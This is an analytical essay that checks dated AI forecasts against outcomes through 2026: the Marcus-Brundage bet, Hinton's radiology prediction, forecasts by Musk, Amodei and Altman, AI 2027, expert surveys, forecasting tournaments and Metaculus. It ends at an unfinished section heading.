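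The three remaining tasks are the most demanding. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so even if it does everything else, it must also produce at least one of a Pulitzer-caliber pair of books, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Cotra's results provide only indirect evidence about the first two. By August 2026 AI had probably made a passable game, but not an excellent one or a festival-standard film. A novel can be of prize-winning quality without winning a prize, so the judges will have to rely on their own taste or ask people who award such prizes.

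A scientific discovery may be Brundage's best chance of the three, given how quickly AI has advanced in research mathematics. But a person suggested working on the Jacobian conjecture, and disproving one conjecture doesn't shift a paradigm. Mathematics also has no Nobel Prize. R&D World quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on a physicist who gave a model a problem he had worked on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. This is an anecdote from an executive whose company sells AI models, and again a person chose the problem. The deadline is also a problem, because it usually takes years to see whether a discovery has changed its field, and the judges may not want to wait that long.

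AI might do seven of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 on a generous reading of the terms, and two or three on a strict one. Brundage needs eight to win. A reader of the original terms told Marcus that they probably favored him, because the prize-caliber tasks go beyond what most people would expect of AGI. That seems right, so a win for Marcus would be better evidence about whether AI can do exceptional work than about whether language models understand films and novels.

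Marcus counts far fewer. At the end of 2025 he wrote that no system had solved more than four tasks, "or maybe any", and Taylor agreed about the four. Marcus returned to the list on 2 September 2026 in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), responding to Musk's latest forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He put the number solved at about zero and said that machines still struggle with "a zillion things", starting with not making things up. Zero is a reasonable count if "solved" means that a panel has tested a system and found it reliable. But the bet is about what is feasible, and the evidence from video games makes zero hard to defend by that standard.

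### Whether coding tools vindicate him

Marcus has praised Claude Code and argued that tools like it vindicate hybrid systems. Claude Code combines a language model with ordinary software, which manipulates symbols by fixed rules. The software lets the model search files, run the programs it writes and see whether they pass their tests. The online profile *Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that systems which add reasoning steps and tools to a neural network have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

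Marcus was already using this definition in his 2022 essay, before the tools succeeded, when he counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it used search as well as neural networks. He was arguing against a view held by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had told European Union leaders that further investment in symbol-manipulating approaches would be "a huge mistake". A model that runs Python programs to check its work gives little support to the view that AI should do without symbols altogether.

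But a defender of language models can reply that nobody doubted computers were useful. Marcus wrote in the 2022 essay that virtually all software works by manipulating symbols, and by that standard any model connected to any program would count as a hybrid. In AlphaGo, engineers designed the search and how the networks fit into it. In a coding tool, the language model writes the program and controls when it runs and how errors are handled. It learned to do much of this from examples, which is the approach Marcus thought would fall short. On this argument, the model is like a person using a calculator, who still has to understand the problem.

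Marcus's support from other researchers is also narrower than it may appear. R&D World reports that Richard Sutton, known for an essay arguing that methods that exploit computing power win in the end, praised him for arguing early and well that language models have limits. Agreeing about the limits doesn't commit Sutton to symbols as the remedy.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare the same model with and without its tools. If most of the ability disappears without them, Marcus's account looks better. OpenAI's olympiad result counts against him, because the model had no tools and he had expected symbols to help in mathematics. Large programs may be different, because even an excellent programmer needs to run the code to find out what is wrong with it.

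## Predictions of fast progress that had a date

Marcus made several of his forecasts in reply to proponents such as Elon Musk, who expected much faster progress. The proponents' forecasts need to be checked the same way as his, by comparing what they predicted with what had happened by the date they gave.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, as The New Republic quotes him. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a fuller version, in which he added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read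 scans better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depended on how many scans patients would need and what else radiologists do, which Hinton knew much less about.

The prediction had failed by 2021, but it is less clear whether it had come true by the end of 2026. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and general-purpose AI models on difficult cases. In September 2025 the radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for a newer model.

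A second version of the test, in 2026, let both people and models answer "I don't know" and took away points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model had nearly caught up. It lost mainly because it answered when it should have said "I don't know", which matters a great deal if nobody checks its answers.

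Software built for radiology may do better than these general models. According to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), no general-purpose model passed any of 70 mock papers based on an exam for radiologists, although the company that ran this comparison makes a specialised rival. The best trial, reported by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 Swedish women who had breast screening. For half of them, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the scan. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists, with no more false alarms. It also cut the work of reading scans by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But a radiologist still read every scan,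 so the trial doesn't show that AI alone does better than radiologists.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a press release from November 2026, comes closest to what Hinton predicted. It claims AI-drafted reports had serious errors no more often than the radiologists' original reports. The results are preliminary, and the company ran the study itself. If independent researchers confirm them, the ten-year version of Hinton's prediction will look roughly right for the kinds of scan the study covered.

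His advice, however, was plainly bad. An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. In 2025 their average salary was $571,000, and radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places. There were 7,469 job openings in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

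Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton doesn't test what he predicted. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, mentions a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists take scans and don't interpret them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his prediction as missed because the number of radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but the sentence the ledger quotes is about performance, and employment can rise while machines get better at the work.

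Radiologists kept their jobs for several reasons. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. Most AI products check one type of image for one condition, so covering a normal day's work would take dozens of them. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurers, pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. At an event, he said his timing was off by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which would move the date to around 2031. In June 2026, he called the forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe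 Out Radiologists*. He said that cheaper readings had led doctors to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans.

This is a fuller admission than most forecasters make. But saying that he meant only image analysis doesn't defend his advice to stop training radiologists, which would have made sense only if reading scans were nearly the whole job. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but that prediction can't be shown to be wrong because it has no date.

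### Musk's moving deadlines

For more than ten years, Musk has made confident forecasts with short deadlines, first about Tesla's cars and then about AI in general. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his two forecasts from 2024 and 2025.

| Said | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy" for cars in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
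| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis, "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | See below |
| August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |

The car forecasts are easy to judge, since Tesla still had employees riding in its taxis at the end of 2025. The AI forecasts are harder to judge because Musk didn't say in 2024 what "smarter" meant. By the end of 2025 a language model knew more facts than any one person and could win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, so a generous judge could call the claim partly true. In 2025 Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". Under that definition, the forecast fails if any person is still better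 at even one task. It has little chance of coming true by the end of 2026, since radiologists were still ahead on the scored version of RadLE that year.

Musk nearly always predicts that a milestone is one or two years away. Someone who always says "next year" gives no more warning of when it will arrive than someone who says every January that no machine will pass the Turing test that year. If AI does everything digital better than people by the end of 2027, Musk will have been right, but people who relied on his earlier forecasts would have expected it in 2025 and 2026.

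### Amodei and the share of code

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might later be writing "essentially all of the code". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the first milestone between June and September 2025 and the second by about March 2026.

*2025 in AI predictions* judges the 90% forecast false "in the relevant sense", and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also thought it hadn't come true, though it called the situation complicated. According to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), later public estimates at major companies were around 25 to 30%. Anthropic, by contrast, says Claude wrote over 80% of the code that was accepted into the company's shared programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February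 2025.

Amodei defended himself in October 2025 by saying that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's later figure of "over 80%", since a company whose share was above 90% would probably not describe it that way. Both statements could be true only if they refer to different code.

Counting throwaway scripts may well raise AI's share of code. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines in a week, 800 of them written by AI, and also have AI write 5,000 lines of throwaway scripts to draw graphs or move files. AI wrote 80% of the merged code but 97% of all the code (5,800 ÷ 6,000). This difference in counting may also explain why the head of Claude Code put Anthropic's share higher, at "pretty much 100%", in January 2026. Amodei said only "the code", which most listeners would take to mean code in general. Anthropic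 makes Claude Code and employs many of its keenest users, so its share is about the highest anyone should expect.

Even with the right denominator, the share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much work gets done. Redwood Research cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them 20 to 40% faster, at a time when AI was probably already writing most of the committed code. Typing is a small part of programming. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, read what the AI wrote and find out why it doesn't work.

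Amodei's prediction was wrong for the world at large and, by Anthropic's published figure, too early even for his own company. But he was much closer than anyone who had expected the share to stay where it was. At Anthropic it rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months, and few critics predicted a rise like that.

Anthropic made a larger forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research gave this a 6% chance and proposed counting the forecast as failed if, by July 2027, AI clearly can't do AI research with almost no human help and can't do most remote office work either. Redwood also complained, reasonably, that apart from the code figure Anthropic had made no predictions for earlier dates that would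 show whether the forecast was on course. So Redwood drew up a schedule that Anthropic might accept, in which engineers work about five times faster by September 2026 and AI takes over research engineering by December.

Redwood Research based part of its case on a trend measured by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete. The trend implied that AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time at the end of 2026. In May, METR listed a model at 16 hours or more. Progress on this measure was therefore faster than the sceptics had assumed, but this is still a long way from the full automation that Anthropic's forecast requires.

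### Altman's agents

In January 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, gave examples of tasks for such agents, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels.

A year later, the computer scientist Newport wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Agents had become good at programming, but nothing comparable had appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had been making "overpredictions" and spoke of a decade of agents instead of a year.

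AI Forecast Ledger also marks Altman's forecast as missed, but taken literally, the forecast was very hard to get wrong. "May" fits almost any probability, and a single coding agent at one company could count as the first to join the workforce. Programmers did hand whole tasks to agents in 2025. The second half of the forecast, about company output, is the part that can fail, and the evidence is against it, since coding agents have produced much more code without a matching increase in finished software. Newport goes too far when he says that none of it happened, but Altman encouraged readers to expect far more than he literally claimed.

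### Forecasters who grade themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a story about AI year by year, starting in 2022. In the story, companies train large models on text and images and tune them to hold conversations, and these chatbots attract enormous hype. In 2025 AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, and in 2026 AI assistants become common. AI-driven propaganda and censorship also divide the story's internet into separate political territories.

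He was right about the chatbots and the assistants, when many experts expected neither. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, because in November 2022 Meta announced a program that played it at a strong human level. The internet has not divided as clearly as he described. People still read the essay largely because so much of it came true, while many other stories from 2021 are forgotten, so its success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere, since ten independent details that are each 70% likely have less than a 3% chance of all coming true.

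In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, which makes many more numerical predictions. In its scenario, an AI company automates its own research, which speeds up progress so much that AI far exceeds human abilities by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In August 2026 they raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

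A percentage of pace is the time a milestone takes in the story divided by the time it takes in reality. If AI reaches a benchmark score after six and a half months in the story and ten months in reality, progress on that measure is at 65% of the predicted pace. The grade for the whole story combines the percentages from all the measures.

A combined figure of 65% could mean that every measure is a little slow, or that half are on schedule and the other half have hardly moved. The figure can also depend on whether progress is counted in doublings or as a share of the increase. If the story has a quantity growing from 1 to 8 and it only reaches 4, it has completed two of three doublings (67%) but only three-sevenths of the increase (43%).

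The percentage can't be reliably turned into a new date, because the story doesn't move at a steady pace. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and slow progress in 2025 is weak evidence of whether that will happen. The story has AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028. At 70 to 90%, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, evidently didn't think this calculation was reliable, since *2025 in AI predictions* records that his median settings for a forecasting model put an automated coder in May 2031.

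The title *AI 2027* gives an earlier year than the forecasts published with the story, which put the median date for the superhuman coder at roughly 2028. Kokotajlo's later remark in 2025, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", is consistent with those forecasts, though Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed it among the year's worst takes. Still, anyone who puts a year in a title should expect readers to remember it. If 2027 passes without an automated AI company, people will say that the forecast failed, although it wasn't quite what the authors forecast.

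### Do the errors have a pattern?

Keenable lists 29 missed deadlines, from Turing onwards, and concludes that forecasters were rarely wrong about direction but were too confident, claimed too much and allowed too little time. A more specific theory is that proponents are roughly right about when AI will be capable of something, but expect people to adopt it sooner than they do and overestimate how reliable it will be.

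Predictions of fast progress in capability have held up mainly for software and mathematics. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure they could, at least half the time. But driverless cars were late both as a technology and as a business, and Hinton's five-year prediction for radiology was far too short. Forecasters have also overestimated test scores. One predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, by the end of 2025, but a leading model at the end of the year scored 37.2%.

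The part about reliability fits better. Altman's agents could do many of the individual steps in an office task, and the models in the second RadLE test often found the right diagnosis, but neither was reliable enough to work unsupervised. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and doesn't correct its own errors, it will complete a twenty-step task correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The need for supervision also helps explain why deployment comes late, since an employer who has to check every step saves much less than the demonstration suggested.

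These cases can't show how often proponents are wrong, because people remember forecasts that failed badly. Keenable lists only misses. It even includes Brooks's prediction that the popular press would declare the era of deep learning over by 2020, which Brooks marked as correct. AI Forecast Ledger counts one success in five settled forecasts, but that success is Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast, which he gave a probability of only a little over 16%. A fair sample has to be collected before anyone knows the results. *2025 in AI predictions* comes closer, because Jessica Taylor gathers forecasts every year and returns to them later. Most of those she has graded for 2025 expected too much of AI, but she warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make a notable prediction about the next year or two.

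## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Expert panels and forecasting tournaments avoid the bias in lists of missed deadlines. Organisers ask many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers, collect probabilities or dates, and score all the forecasts afterwards. Brooks, Marcus and Musk never answered a common list of questions, so nobody can compare their forecasts this way.

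### The 2016 survey of researchers

In May and June 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The 352 who replied estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it tried. Each person saw four milestones picked at random. The table shows the year by which the researchers, taken together, gave each milestone a 50% chance of being feasible. These dates come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the February 2023 verdicts come from Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

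| Milestone | 50% date | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | No |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Yes |
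| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2026 | Yes |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | Yes |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | No |
| Turn a short video into a realistic one from another angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
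| Routinely prove publishable theorems that it thought of itself | 2059 | No |

Milestones in text, speech and code came earlier than forecast, while those in games and robotics came later. Whether AI had met the essay milestone was a close call. ChatGPT wrote an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution for the Rethink Priorities post, and a friend of the post's author, a history teacher, gave it 5 out of 9. He thought that GPT-4, released soon afterwards, would have met the standard.

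The mathematics dates now look far too late. AI systems won olympiad gold in 2025 and got perfect scores in 2026, so they can probably now match the best Putnam entrants, more than twenty years earlier than forecast. The last milestone in the table is harder to judge because the system must also propose the theorems, whereas a person suggested the Jacobian conjecture. In a new AI Impacts survey in 2023, researchers put publishable theorems 22 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That moved the date to about 2045, which also looks late.

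Rethink Priorities counted ten of the 32 milestones as done, and the researchers' probabilities had implied about nine. Their average Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.31 for a no-change forecast. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers judged the overall pace well. They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, based on their total of nine, would have scored 0.22, almost as well. That comparison is slightly unfair to them because the scoring method rounded their probabilities down. For example, a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% after five and a half.

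The survey also showed that small changes in a question can move a forecast by years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years. Others, asked how likely AI was to be able to do so within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%.

The effect was even larger for general AI. The researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those asked about every occupation instead gave a 50% chance within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date can't sensibly be later than the first.

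Later surveys are therefore more useful for their direction than for their dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, although they expected several nearer milestones sooner than before. The date was still 2060 in 2022, but a year later, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

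In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four tests. Forecasters on the Hypermind platform competed for $5,000 in prizes per question. Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
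|---|---|---|
| MATH (school contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected AI to pass 50% on MATH in 2025, which had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly optimistic. But the size of the miss depended on timing, because Google happened to publish the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due, and the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the MATH forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

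Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which explains some of the misses but not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would beat the one AI reached in 2022.

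Forecasters did better the following year, once they had seen how fast scores could rise. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself about level with Metaculus, followed by the experts and then the superforecasters in a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. Superforecasters are people chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts, and the ranking covered two questions. He also had to estimate how the tournament's participants would do, because they had forecast 2024 instead of 2023.

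In 2022 he suspected, based on hallway conversations, that machine-learning researchers would be even further off than the Hypermind forecasters. By 2023 he thought experts could forecast fairly well when they wrote down numbers and had some money at stake.

The direction of forecasters' errors can depend on what they are asked about. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, but that error was small enough to be due to chance. The errors roughly cancelled, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias towards fast or slow progress.

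Prieto warns against relying too much on this pattern, which might suggest that AI does better in tests than in the world. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers used mainly for physical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conference deadlines fall. About 70% of the forecasts did better than treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely, which is a low bar.

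Metaculus has defended its record on AI after a critic called its yes-or-no forecasts "near chance". On 64 such questions, its users' combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A version that gave more weight to people with good records got 0.182, while answering 50% every time would get 0.25. The defence is partly fair, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score about 0.2 on hard questions. But Metaculus didn't compare its users with a forecast that nothing will change, which is often harder to beat than answering 50% every time.

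### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the four-stage Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

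By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results for AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
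| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% probability and the experts gave it 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecaster who had called gold impossible would have scored 1, only slightly worse than the superforecasters.

For the benchmarks in the other three rows, people forecast a range of possible scores, and the percentages are probably the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a forecast centred exactly on the right answer would show 50%, not 100%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY would then be close to ideal, but the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU would still be very poor.

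The experts were more accurate on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions may help explain the tie. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which improved their accuracy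 on AI but reduced it on climate.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

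FRI had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose forecasts of catastrophic risk by 2100 to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and the risks they gave were close to zero. On average, people who thought AI was likely to cause a catastrophe were about as accurate on the short-term questions as those who thought the danger tiny. This doesn't show that short-term accuracy is irrelevant to long-term judgement, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and participants differed too little in accuracy for a modest relationship to stand out.

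The next questions are due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI experts at 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. Asking the same people repeatedly shows how they respond to new results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the first forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. However, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

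In November and December 2025, the panel's experts forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

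The experts probably underestimated progress, but by less than the apparent gain of five years in a few weeks suggests. The test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get five or more out of 15 right about 16% of the time. The way FRI settles the question also exaggerates the gain, because later sets of problems can raise the recorded score but not lower it.

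Task length is a better measure because it is based on more problems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can fit a curve and estimate the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. An 80% figure of three hours means the model completes about four in five tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The model may finish them much faster.

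In April 2026, the longest task length AI had reached at 80% success was an hour and a half. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant that most of the expected increase had happened in under three weeks. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her January forecast for the year, which used task lengths at 50% success, already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

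The experts' forecasts also fit together poorly. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, task lengths would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have compared their two answers.

Forecasts were more accurate in another survey from the same period, the one where Cotra came third. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts that 421 people made in it for the end of 2025. Half of these people expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which made them far more optimistic about AI than most experts. Their median forecasts were very close on FrontierMath (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%) and on a test of machine-learning research. They were too high on SWE-bench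 Verified, a programming test (88%, against 80.9%), and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%).

However, they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so forecasters sometimes underestimate AI's economic effects. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Forecasters in the group who expected general AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

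### Dates for general AI

In the spring of 2026, the median forecast date for general AI was 2050 among the LEAP experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. To qualify as general AI, a system must be on sale to customers and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

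The experts also gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The 2050 date assumes that they will agree by then. Without that assumption, the date with an even chance is the one to which the experts' assumption-based forecast gives 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That date is around 2057, about halfway between their 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. The wording about agreement can also cause confusion, because a prediction about what colleagues will say isn't quite a prediction about AI. FRI had already corrected its report on an earlier question of this indirect kind after readers spotted a mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

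Metaculus's users expect general AI much sooner. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 as the forecast date for "weakly general AI". That date had moved later over the previous few years, even as AI reached many benchmark scores early.

The definition probably explains part of this. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a Turing test, answer Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. A record on MATH satisfies none of these conditions by itself, and somebody has to run the tests. Another Metaculus question uses a stricter definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics requirement could delay the date past the arrival of AI that can do remote office work. But a system might meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's forecasters also seem unusually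 interested in AI, so their dates may be earlier than those of a more typical group.

Forecast dates also move later when a milestone hasn't arrived yet. If a forecaster always gives it a 20% chance of arriving in the next year, their median date is always about three years away. Every January, that date moves a year later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about AI.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates that well-known forecasters have given for general AI. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, the year of the olympiad medals, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Many of these forecasters evidently don't treat a high benchmark score as strong evidence that general AI is near. This is reasonable, but it means that a forecaster can be wrong about every benchmark without having to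 change their date for general AI.

### Are AI models now as good as superforecasters?

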